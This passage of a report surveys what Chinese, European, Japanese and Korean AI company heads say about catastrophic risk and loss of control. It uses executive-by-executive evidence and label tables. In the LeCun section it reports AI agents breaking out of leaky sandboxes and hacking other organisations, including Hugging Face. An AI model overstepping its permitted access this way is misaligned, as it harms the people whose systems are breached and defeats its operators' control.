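Much of this would fit into an essay by Amodei. A system that redesigns itself until it exceeds human ability is also the starting point of most arguments about loss of control, including the one about an intelligence explosion that scientists at Peking University had already published. Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future," and described programmers who give an instruction at night and find a finished system in the morning, but he did not mention anything that could go wrong.

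He had commercial reasons for this. In the same speech he promoted a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI infrastructure. ChinaTalk's introduction to Afra's column pointed out that Alibaba's share price had jumped and that its managers had every financial incentive to promote the story. The episode also bears on the charge of "doom marketing" against Amodei, because Wu heavily promoted the power of his company's technology without mentioning extinction.

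zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost that Wu repeated his three stages, in slightly different words, at Wuzhen on the day Chen spoke there. On this evidence, Wu is silent as of late 2025. He never denied the risk, so "rejects" would be too strong, but like Tim Cook he had an obvious chance to mention it and didn't.

### Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Baidu

Zhang Peng of Z.ai is the clearest exception to the quiet among Chinese AI executives. He acknowledged the risk in writing by signing the red-lines statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence. Calling for a prohibition is much stronger than what Pichai said when an interviewer pressed him. Zhang's label is weaker than "warns" because the two signatures are the only evidence.

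This report does not label Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Yan Junjie of MiniMax or Robin Li of Baidu. The Future of Life Institute did not grade their companies in 2026. Calling them silent would require checking every interview, speech and post of their careers, most of them in Chinese, rather than relying on a general impression that Chinese founders are quiet. If these three have spoken about catastrophe, the case that Chinese executives are quiet about it would be much weaker, since they are half of the six executives.

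| Head | Company | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | Silent | Two interviews by January 2025; no mention of danger in a four-hour meeting leaked in 2026 |
| Eddie Wu | Alibaba | Silent | Speech on superintelligence, September 2025, with no danger named |
| Zhang Peng | Z.ai | Acknowledges | Signed a red-lines statement and a call for prohibition |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot | None | Record too little known |
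| Yan Junjie | MiniMax | None | Record too little known |
| Robin Li | Baidu | None | Record too little known |

A company can act on a danger without its head making speeches about it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, for example, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse.

The decision matters more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, than for one that stays on its maker's servers. Once Moonshot published the parameters in early November, it could no longer monitor users or cut them off. Removing the material beforehand was one of the few precautions that would still work after publication, though a determined user could train some of the skill back in. Most cyberattacks are also far from catastrophic in the sense of mass death. The case is evidence of concern about misuse, but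 not of Yang's views on loss of control.

### The argument from political constraint

Wang explains why these executives say so little by pointing first to the state's role in deciding what AI is for. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it has since made AI part of its strategy for technological self-reliance, industrial upgrading and national security. Once the state has marked a technology as strategic, it uses subsidies, procurement and directives to push companies, banks and research institutes in one direction. Founders understand that the state decides the big questions, such as whose values AI should serve and what limits it should obey. A Chinese executive who published a plan for governing superintelligence would be intruding on the party's business, whereas an American executive who did so would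 be taking part in an open argument.

Wang then explains how founders learned this. Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, criticised financial regulators in 2020 and largely dropped out of public view. She calls this a five-year disappearance, though he did surface from time to time. More recently the authorities barred executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale on national security grounds. Other business people have disappeared for a time, and some have gone to prison. Wang calls the result an "I know my place" mentality. Her example is Wang Xingxing, head of the robot maker Unitree, who says in every interview that he builds humanoid robots because it makes money.

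Afra's account of the years after Ma's speech supports Wang's. Regulators cancelled the share offering of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which would have been the largest in history. In 2021 they acted against other technology firms, including the ride-hailing company Didi, which they later fined $1.2 billion. The founder of Meituan, a delivery company, drew scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as criticism of the state. Afra writes that many founders came to fear saying the wrong thing in public. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Wang quotes Afra in her essay, but the events are well known.

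DeepSeek is under closer control than most. Besides the reported order not to engage with the media without approval, Tristan Harris, the host of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, said that the authorities had begun tracking its employees' passports. The reported media order is a specific constraint on Liang, and it covers every subject.

The weak point in the argument is that none of its examples involves anyone being punished or censored for saying that AI might escape human control. Ma criticised regulators, and Manus tried to sell itself to an American company. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose posts the authorities deleted, had objected to state surveillance. Wang also lists articles that the censors removed, which included calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools, questions about whether China was becoming an "AI island", and warnings that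 AI would lower the quality of creative work. The examples are good evidence that founders have reason to be careful in general, but poor evidence that catastrophe is a forbidden subject.

Wu was willing to tell a large audience that machines will soon surpass humanity and redesign themselves. Frightened executives who are unsure what they can safely say might plausibly avoid almost any topic, but if fear is what keeps executives like Wu quiet, it must mainly affect what they say about AI's dangers.

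### Officials and scientists on loss of control

Some Chinese institutions can openly address catastrophic risks from AI. China's national AI safety standards explicitly cover these risks, including loss of control, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Brian Tse, head of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry.

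Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that several of the association's experts seem truly worried about catastrophic risk. The three researchers were less sure that the government is, and attributed its support mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions. The association does not test models, and it had not yet brought about strict safety rules in China. It is therefore weak evidence of how worried Beijing is, but much better evidence that a Chinese institution can discuss catastrophic risk openly.

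Scientists have been doing so for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three of them. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, a founder of the field in China, told the Wuzhen conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He has also said that people will lose control of machines that become more intelligent than they are. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security, so he has some interest in making the problem sound serious. Wu and Chen did not discuss loss of control when they appeared at the Wuzhen conference in 2025.

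Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that would match or exceed the human brain. He was hopeful, but admitted that nobody could know whether we would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper that named three sources of risk from AGI: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine consciousness that people cannot control. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he preferred faster work on defences, saying that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

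Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed body. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other is a 45-degree line. His laboratory also does much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

Logogram finds some of this thinking muddled. For instance, the 2021 paper recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving machines human values, and soon afterwards calls that approach extremely difficult. Whatever the quality of the arguments, the three men were not trying to impress foreigners, since they made most of these remarks in Chinese, many of them in speeches to Chinese audiences.

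On 10 September 2026 the state-run Chinese site Guangming Online carried a Global Times story, translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI might destroy humanity within the decade. Chinese state media can easily report an American company's fears, so this is weaker evidence of Chinese concern than a Chinese scientist speaking for himself. However, Caixin's *深圳数据经济研究院王捷：不应让年轻人独自承担AI带来的转型成本* (2026) reported that Wang Jie of the Shenzhen Data Economy Research Institute warned at a forum in November 2026 against underestimating the risk of AI escaping control, along with vanishing entry-level jobs and unequal opportunities.

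### Whether entrepreneurs lack a licence

Defenders of the constraint argument can accept all this and reply that scientists and officials are allowed to discuss catastrophe but entrepreneurs are not. Singer and colleagues describe academics as the main channel for policy ideas in the Chinese system, and often as advisers to party leaders, so discussing loss of control is part of a professor's job. A founder who did so might seem to be telling the state that it has backed a dangerous industry. Logogram says that intellectuals have considerable leeway until the top leadership has settled its view, which suggests that what can be said depends on the subject as well as the speaker.

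Zhou's career fits this idea in one respect. He led AI work at JD.com, a large online retailer, before running a state-backed laboratory. He says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but his public statements on safety are more recent. Yet many scientists around the world started talking about safety only after ChatGPT appeared, so the timing may have nothing to do with his employer.

The licence theory has more trouble explaining Zhang Peng, who runs a company but signed both statements, one of which asked for a prohibition on what his industry is racing to build. Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua, where concern about catastrophic risk is common, and it may have kept some of the professors' licence. But if that licence extends so easily to a company executive, it is hard to see why Liang or Wu could not have signed too.

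Companies also influence policy by means other than speeches. Sheehan traced the history of a Chinese regulation on deepfakes and found that Tencent, which owns WeChat, disliked the word "deepfake". The company published reports on "deep synthesis", a friendlier name for the same technology, and the new term ended up in the regulation's title. Tse says that the technology and policy worlds are closely intertwined in Chinese cities. A founder with a worry may therefore take it to an official he already knows, where an American founder would write an essay. Outsiders can't tell how often catastrophic risk comes up in those conversations.

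A simpler explanation than fear is that many Chinese AI executives never expected superintelligence, so they have no reason to warn about it. Sheehan points out that the founders of the leading American labs were thinking about extinction from the start. Most Chinese firms grew out of other concerns. Selina Xu, a technology analyst on the same podcast, said that outside a few labs such as DeepSeek, Chinese firms concentrate on applications and profit. Huawei's Eric Xu gave a related explanation in September 2026, saying that Chinese labs cannot yet perceive the risks American labs report, according to Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*.

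This explanation fits the many application companies well. It explains less about Liang, who expects general intelligence, and Wu, who does too if he meant what he said. In America that belief came with fear, but neither man has voiced that fear. Commercial advantage is probably enough to explain Wu's silence. The causes of Liang's silence can't be separated, because he may be both unworried and under orders, in which case he would not start warning about the risks if the orders were lifted.

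## European company heads on catastrophic risk

Arthur Mensch's company, Mistral, is in much the same commercial position as Liang Wenfeng's DeepSeek. Both trail the American labs and publish open-weight models. Unlike Liang, Mensch gives interviews constantly, and nobody has ordered him to keep quiet. Liang's record leaves unclear what a challenger's founder says about catastrophic risk when he can speak freely, and Mensch's helps answer that.

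### Mensch's statements from 2024 to 2026

Mensch worked at Google DeepMind's Paris lab before he co-founded Mistral in 2023, but he did not share the worries of DeepMind's head, Hassabis, about catastrophic risk. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that technology executives had a "very religious" fascination with machines that surpass people. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said, adding that he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI. Hogg (2025), in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, suggested that Mensch's wish for light regulation in Europe might partly explain his position.

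The comparison with God is a jibe that suggests why people might want to believe in AGI, but it gives no reason why a machine could not match a person at most mental work. Mensch did not think the technology was weak, since he predicted in the same interview that workers would have to retrain within about two years, faster than in earlier industrial revolutions.

He also told TIME that year, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." He wanted European lawmakers to regulate how people used general-purpose models, not the models themselves.

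Mensch made his fullest statement on catastrophe at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Altman had just proposed an international body for AI like the one that oversees atomic energy, and had said that true superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology* a few weeks earlier. When Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about such warnings on 20 February, he called the extreme risks "still science fiction" and the speeches about them "largely diversions, very deliberately crafted". Le Monde published the interview as *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Mensch said the real near-term danger was AI's massive influence on how people think and vote, and that the people who controlled the tools for this were the ones talking about extreme risks.

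Mensch's claim about the danger is milder than it sounds, because "still" and "near-term" leave room for something worse later. His claim about the motives of those who warn of it is harder to defend. Amodei was arguing about superintelligence in 2013, years before he had a company to protect, and he listed AI companies among the dangers in his January essay, which would be odd if he meant it as a diversion. A company could still use its founder's sincere fear to its advantage, but Mensch offered no evidence that any had. Worries about elections and loss of control could also both turn out to be justified.

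Mensch also told reporters in Paris on 28 May 2026 that "we'll be fine", but he was talking about people's anguish over how AI is changing their work, according to Oman Observer's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres*, which carried the Reuters story. He said that people had been anxious about new things before and would learn to use this one efficiently. Because the remark was about jobs, it is almost no evidence of whether he expects a catastrophe.

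In June he again questioned the motives of his American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing them of "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). He again attributed their calls for regulation to a wish to keep competitors out. After the slowdown call, he similarly described the American safety debate as a cover for his rivals' "negligence", as Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'*.

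By October Mensch was claiming that Mistral was only a few months behind the Americans. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported that he praised the company's new model, Large 4, for working on a task for hours, and again played down apocalyptic risks. If he is right about the gap, he may soon run a frontier lab himself. He would then be a serious counterexample to the view that the heads of frontier labs warn about risk because they see the most capable systems first.

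### The dangers Mensch does name

École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) reports a talk in which Mensch described three dangers to national independence to students at his old engineering school. The first is industrial. If AI partly automates most business processes, he said, Europe should not import 80 per cent of the technology from America and China. The second is military, since AI can make drones more autonomous and weapons more lethal. The third is influence, because people empathise with AI assistants, which he thinks makes the assistants ten times as persuasive as social networks. He said that two companies that owned everyone's access to information would have "excessive power to control thought", and that democracy could not survive that.

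On another occasion he said the greatest threat from AI was people becoming lazy, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Mistral AI CEO Sounds Alarm*, which contrasted this with the fear of rogue machines.

The three dangers he described to the students suit Mistral's business well, because a strong European supplier is the answer to each. A manufacturer that fears dependence on American models can buy French ones. Mistral supplies the French military and has developed models with Helsing, a European defence company. A European assistant would also reduce the influence of ChatGPT and Grok over what people read. The usual remedies for catastrophic risk, such as licences and outside testing, offer Mistral no such benefit.

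But a danger can be real even when it is commercially convenient. In June 2026 Anthropic abruptly cut off non-American users from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the American government issued a directive citing national security. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treated this as a wake-up call for Europe. The Next Web reported that Mistral's new marketing chief publicly thanked Anthropic and the American government for showing why Mistral was in "such an interesting position". Mensch conceded the same week that his company did not yet have the best language models. Mistral's latest valuation was then about €11.7 billion, and it rose to €21 billion in September. The cut-off probably contributed to the rise, though nobody can say how much.

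Mensch comes closest to catastrophic risk when he talks about cyberattacks. On 12 May 2026 he testified to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military code bases* reported his warning that current models can orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. He added that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same flaws as Mythos. He concluded that the French army should not let Mythos scan its code, because it would then depend on Anthropic almost irreversibly.

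Mensch's testimony is difficult to reconcile with what he told TIME in 2024. If openly published models can help run an attack, publishing them carries some risk, because the developer cannot take them back. Models improved a great deal in the two years between, and he may have changed his mind. He might also answer that defenders gain as much as attackers do. But he at least conceded in his testimony that the capability is dangerous.

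Mensch used a different argument when Pope Leo XIV called for the world to "disarm" AI in an encyclical that May. The Pope wanted people to keep control of any decision to kill and countries to agree to slow the arms race. Three days later Mensch told reporters that everyone at Mistral was for peace, but that threatening adversaries were already using AI and Europe needed its own. The Next Web's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026) noted that he was defending an existing line of business. His reasoning closely resembles Amodei's January 2026 argument against a pause, that rivals would carry on regardless, though the two men disagree completely about whether the technology might get out of hand.

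Mensch can sound as grave as any of the Americans. In October 2026 he published an essay, *Build or surrender*, against European leaders who wanted to leave the most advanced models to America and China. He predicted that Europe would end up in "economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations", according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He pointed out that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. These concerns are about who owns AI and who pays for it, and his fear of thought control is about what other people might do with it. Amodei shares that fear, but he also thinks that AI systems themselves might act against everyone.

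It is impossible to say how far Mensch's opinions come from his commercial interests, because there is so little record of his views from before he had them. Altman's 2015 blog post predates OpenAI's launch, but Mensch became a public figure as the head of a start-up that was trying to catch up with Altman's.

Mensch has clearly felt free to contradict a pope and European leaders. On catastrophic risk, however, he has hardly needed to contradict the French government, because it is sceptical as well. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that he could see the "self-interest" in the leading companies' calls for everyone else to slow down. Officials are unlikely to punish Mensch for warning about extinction, though investors and customers might wonder why he was doing it.

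### Yann LeCun at AMI Labs

Yann LeCun is a better test of whether commercial interest leads company heads to dismiss catastrophic risk, because he held his views long before he ran a company. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. He dismissed the idea of an AI takeover for years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company he founded.

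LeCun's best-known remark as a company head, that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, comes from a Fortune headline of 1 October 2026 and is not quite what he said. In the article, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he used those words about recent incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On extinction, he said he was not worried "at all". The difference is small, since both versions reject the risk. He had earlier come closer to giving an estimate, telling Axios that any figure was a wild guess but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner reported.

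LeCun blamed the incidents, including the July hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on bad engineering. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes, the sealed test environments that should have contained the agents, "leaky and horribly designed". He thought the incidents were entirely preventable and that many AI labs did not understand the basics of cybersecurity.

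Forlini pointed out that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week, calling it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". Both men therefore accept that the labs are careless, but they draw opposite conclusions. LeCun takes the incidents as proof that better engineering would solve the problem. The researcher's worry makes sense if one doubts that the engineering will improve before the agents do. An agent that pursues its assigned task by means its operators never wanted is also a standard example of misalignment, so LeCun's phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" is less reassuring than he intended.

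At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, covered in iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), Yann LeCun said that AI conquering the world was science fiction. He said present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly replay knowledge people have already accumulated. He added that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also argued that because AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take charge.

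Most of these points concern today's systems, but the people LeCun is answering are worried about later ones. His last argument does apply to the future. If progress is gradual, people will see problems while they are small and fix them, which is how aircraft became safe. Amodei disputes this, arguing that AI already writes much of the code for the next generation of AI and so speeds up its own development. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software matters here, because Amodei's argument depends on machines excelling at software. LeCun could answer that writing code quickly doesn't supply the ideas needed to build a better machine.

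LeCun has staked his company, AMI Labs, on that answer. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported that he left Meta because he thinks large language models are a dead end. AMI Labs builds "world models" intended for industry, which are meant to understand their physical surroundings well enough to predict what will happen next. If he is right, Anthropic and OpenAI are not close to superintelligence, and customers should take an interest in AMI. He has an obvious commercial motive for this view, but the view led to the company, so the company can't be its source.

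LeCun and Mensch disagree about the motives of the people they criticise. Mensch thinks the American warnings are a calculated diversion that benefits the companies. LeCun thinks Amodei fully believes his own warnings. He called him "completely deluded" and "crazy", and attributed much of the fear inside AI labs to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly concerned with the dangers of AI. He thinks telling people that AI could kill them is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, noted that Amodei has denied being an adherent of the movement.

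Neither diagnosis is much evidence about the size of the risk, since deluded people and cynics are sometimes right. But LeCun's view weakens Mensch's, because LeCun is an eminent critic who has argued with the warners for years and has no sympathy for them, yet he has concluded that they are sincere.

Like the four American warnings, the two Frenchmen's rejections are not fully independent. Mensch's two co-founders, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, came to Mistral from Meta while LeCun was its chief scientist. French AI also has a small circle, whose most prominent members have mostly been skeptical of catastrophic risk.

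### Founders who warned

Emad Mostaque is the best-known exception. He co-founded Stability AI, a London company that popularised Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. In May 2023, while still the company's chief executive, he told the BBC that in the worst case AI "basically controls humanity", according to Fortune (2023). He hoped it would find people "a bit boring" instead, and wondered what democracy would mean alongside AI more capable than its citizens.

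That answer to an interviewer would count only as acknowledgement on its own. But Mostaque also signed several open statements about extinction and has put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, as Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, said when introducing him. That is twice Amodei's figure. Mostaque resigned from Stability AI in March 2024 to work on decentralised AI, according to IQ.wiki's *Emad Mostaque*, and now runs a smaller venture called Intelligent Internet.

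Connor Leahy has been more insistent. He co-founded Conjecture, a London start-up, in 2022 to work on AI safety, and has campaigned for governments to stop the race to superintelligence. *The Compendium*, which he and several colleagues published in 2024, argues that the race is likely to end in human extinction. Conjecture remained small and never had a widely used model like Mistral's.

Mensch and Leahy both helped spread open models. Before Conjecture, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published some of the earliest large open-weight language models. Mensch dismisses the danger and Leahy doesn't, so a commitment to openness doesn't by itself make a founder dismiss it.

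### Who else speaks for European AI

Most other European company heads have said much less about catastrophic risk. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, told Politico in October 2026 that Europe needed its own models, because companies were starting to spend on AI what they used to spend on engineers' salaries and the money was going to America. Mensch makes the same economic argument but also attacks people who warn of catastrophe. One interview about industrial policy is not enough to conclude that Kutylowski has been silent on catastrophic risk, and the same caution applies to the heads of two other German developers, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs.

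| Head | Company | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | Rejects | "Science fiction", February 2026; "fear marketing", June 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | AMI Labs | Rejects | Not worried "at all", October 2026 |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI until 2024; now Intelligent Internet | Warns | AI "basically controls humanity" in the worst case, 2023; later 50 per cent |
| Connor Leahy | Conjecture | Warns | *The Compendium*, 2024 |
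| Jarek Kutylowski | DeepL | None | Economic arguments only, October 2026 |
| Heads of Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs | | None | Record too little known |

The Europeans are split two against two, but none of those who warn today runs a large developer. Demis Hassabis would be an exception if he counted as European. Other apparent exceptions also work for American companies. *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'* (Forsdick, 2026), published in Fortune in September 2026, covered European technology leaders who had joined the calls for a slowdown. The executive it quoted in favour of slowing down was Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and northern Europe. Samer Abu-Ltaif, Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, asked for regulation but complained that fear sometimes drove it. Neither heads a company in the sense used here, and both took positions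 close to their employers'.

The evidence on large European developers therefore comes mainly from Mistral, and one company is too few to show a European pattern. But its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, does show that someone can know the technology, speak without fear of the state and still think the warnings are nonsense. Mistral signed an international safety commitment in 2024, the same year Mensch compared AGI to God. If the Chinese government let Liang Wenfeng speak freely, he might well sound more like Mensch than like Amodei.

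## Company heads in Japan and South Korea

Mensch does not believe in AGI, and LeCun thinks today's language models are a dead end. Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, by contrast, expects superintelligence within about a decade and has staked his company on it. He talks about it often, and the Japanese government does not stop him. Yet he has not been warning about it for years, so expecting superintelligence and being free to speak are not always enough to make a company head warn about it.

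Son counts as a company head because SoftBank sells the means to build AI. It controls Arm, which designs processors, and is planning very large data centres in Ohio and France. It also owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI.

### Son's forecasts

In February 2017 Son told a telecoms fair in Barcelona that computers would exceed human intelligence within 30 years. He said a computer would by then have an IQ 1,000 times the average person's (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). By October 2023 he thought AGI was less than ten years away, according to Fortune (2023).

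He was more specific at SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024. He said AI might be one to ten times smarter than people by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035. AI News noted that he used the term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) only for the second stage. According to Fortune (2024), he also told shareholders that he thought he was "born to realize ASI".

In June 2026 Son brought the date forward. Altman and OpenAI's engineers had told him that an AI model was designing a future model, Quartz (2026) reported. Son reasoned that each model would produce a smarter one until human engineers could no longer keep up, and that the result would be "exponentially smarter than all of us". Amodei also points to AI that helps build its successors, but he sees it as a reason for urgency about safety, while Son took it as a sign that what he hoped for would come sooner.

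Nobody could check whether a machine was 1,000 or 10,000 times cleverer than a person, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Son himself uses the numbers loosely. When a podcast host reminded him in October 2026 of the figure of 10,000, he replied that a thousand was beyond doubt, however one defined it. His dates are more informative, because they show that he expects superintelligence in his lifetime. At 69, he has made building it the goal of his seventies.

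Son predicts more intelligent AI than most American executives do, but his timelines are not always shorter. Amodei expects his "powerful AI" to be less capable than the AI Son predicts, but thinks it could come in one or two years.

### The goldfish comparison

Son has compared people to goldfish at least twice. In October 2023 he was describing those who resisted AI. When he met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul on 5 December 2025, he extended the comparison to everyone.

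He told Lee that the human brain was 10,000 times more capable than a goldfish's and that AI would surpass ours by the same factor. "We will become fish," he said, and AI would become like humans. According to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2025), he also compared the relationship to the one between people and their pets. He said people try to make their pets happy and live in peace with them, and don't need to eat them.

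Lee admitted he felt uneasy. Son reassured him that superintelligent systems would not threaten people physically because they have no biological needs, according to Digital Watch's *Son warns of vast AI leap as SoftBank outlines future risks*. Despite the word "warns" in the headline, Son expected the future he described to be peaceful.

Lee's policy adviser, Kim Yong-beom, gave reporters a starker version, in which Son said that people should stop thinking they could manage, teach or control AI and should learn to live with it. MEXC's *SoftBank’s Masa Son says humans must stop trying to manage, teach* is a cryptocurrency exchange's copy of a report on Kim's summary, so Son's exact words are uncertain. The summary fits the comparison with goldfish, which do not manage or teach their owners.

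Taken literally, Son was predicting a lasting loss of human control, one of the two outcomes this report counts as catastrophic, though he did not think it would be a catastrophe. Musk also expects AI to end up in charge, but he gives odds of things going badly, while Son gave Lee none.

His reassurance is weak because people harm most wild animals without wanting to eat them, for example when they clear a forest for farmland. The argument that machines would seek power because power helps with any goal does not depend on hunger either.

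The comparison with pets is more promising, because a much cleverer being could be fond of us. But pets do well only when their owners care about them, and Son assumed that a superintelligence would care about people, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether Son warns

In October 2024, before he met Lee, Son told Richard Quest of CNN that superintelligence needed regulation and would otherwise be very dangerous, according to a summary on Longport, an investors' site. In the same interview he called for an enormous expansion, estimating that building superintelligence would take 200 million chips and $9 trillion. He thought even this might be too low.

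Son said less about danger in his annual letter to investors in the summer of 2026. In *CEO Message* (Son, 2026), he promised that superintelligence would not replace people and called it "a tool, a colleague, and a partner in our evolution". He wanted it to operate in harmony with human reason and morality, and he expected humanity to become richer, freer and happier "if ASI is used in the right way", but he did not describe what using it wrongly would involve. The letter is hard to reconcile with his comparison, made to Lee six months earlier, of people to goldfish and superintelligence to their owner. He may have changed his mind, or he may have chosen a more comfortable picture for investors.

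On the day he dated the letter, Son told shareholders that it was "blasphemy against AI" to call the boom a bubble, according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). Ono's *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’* (2026) took its headline from a similar remark he made three weeks later. In Japanese, to spit at the sky is to insult others in a way that will fall back on oneself. Both remarks came in discussions of whether AI could repay its cost, so they show his impatience with critics but are poor evidence of what he thought about extinction.

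Masayoshi Son's clearest statement about danger came on 4 October 2026 in Kyoto, at an event alongside an international science conference. He said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control the threat. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, noted that Bloomberg found the remark uncharacteristic and connected it with recent security breaches by AI models. In a fuller account by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Son said that humanity could no longer risk conflict between nations because powerful AI models posed a much graver threat than people did to one another.

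Son's remark is close to a warning by the definition used here, because he raised the subject himself and a threat graver than war between nations sounds like mass death. But he did not say what would happen, or how. He also described the danger as superintelligence in "the wrong hands", which is a risk of misuse, and did not mention that it might do harm even in the right hands.

His interview with a podcast run by Blackstone, an American investment firm, came out later the same month. The host told him that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed, and asked whether he agreed. Son said he did not favour slowing down, because technical progress was itself the solution, according to Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a long Chinese account of the conversation.

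Son compared AI with the car. Societies that adopted cars banned drink-driving, required drivers to stop at red lights and set which side of the road to use. He argued that AI needs similar rules and manners. He also said that defenders should use AI against cyberattacks, and that developers should teach AI agents that some things are wrong, so that the agents are kind as well as capable. nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), an English summary of his views from the same month, also calls for both technology and ethical guidance.

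The comparison with cars is partly right, because roads became much safer while cars became faster, and nobody had to stop making cars. But societies learned which safety rules they needed from many crashes, each of which killed only a few people. People who fear catastrophe think the first serious accident with superintelligence might be too large to learn from. Son's own forecast strengthens this objection. If each model designs a cleverer successor faster than any engineer can follow, people will have much less time to notice mistakes and write rules than they had with cars. He also proposed teaching AI agents good behavior, although by Kim's account he had told Lee to give up the idea that people could teach AI.

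Constantin puts SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI at $64.6 billion. SoftBank finished paying a $30 billion instalment that October and raised the last $10 billion through the largest sale of high-yield bonds on record. A long slowdown would hurt a company that had borrowed so much to invest in OpenAI. Yet Altman, whose company received the money, supported the slowdown call, so a stake in OpenAI does not determine whether someone supports a slowdown. The debt probably makes Son less willing to slow down, but it did not cause his optimism, since he was already enthusiastic about superhuman machines in 2017, seven years before he began investing in OpenAI.

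He fits best under "acknowledges". He conceded the danger to CNN in 2024 and raised it unprompted once, briefly, in Kyoto, but in most of his statements between 2017 and 2026 he predicted happiness. If the Kyoto speech counts as a full warning, he belongs among the warners from October 2026.

Son's record shows that a company head can predict superintelligence for years without making much of its dangers. Eddie Wu of Alibaba did the same in his 2025 speech, but Wu works under a government that has punished outspoken founders, so fear could be the reason. Son doesn't work under such a government. He has also heard from OpenAI's staff how its models are developing and knows roughly what Altman knows, so lack of information is a weak explanation for his greater optimism.

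### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, also builds a family of language models called HyperCLOVA X. On 17 June 2024, a month after signing voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul, it published an AI Safety Framework that addressed two risks Son seldom talks about, loss of control and misuse.

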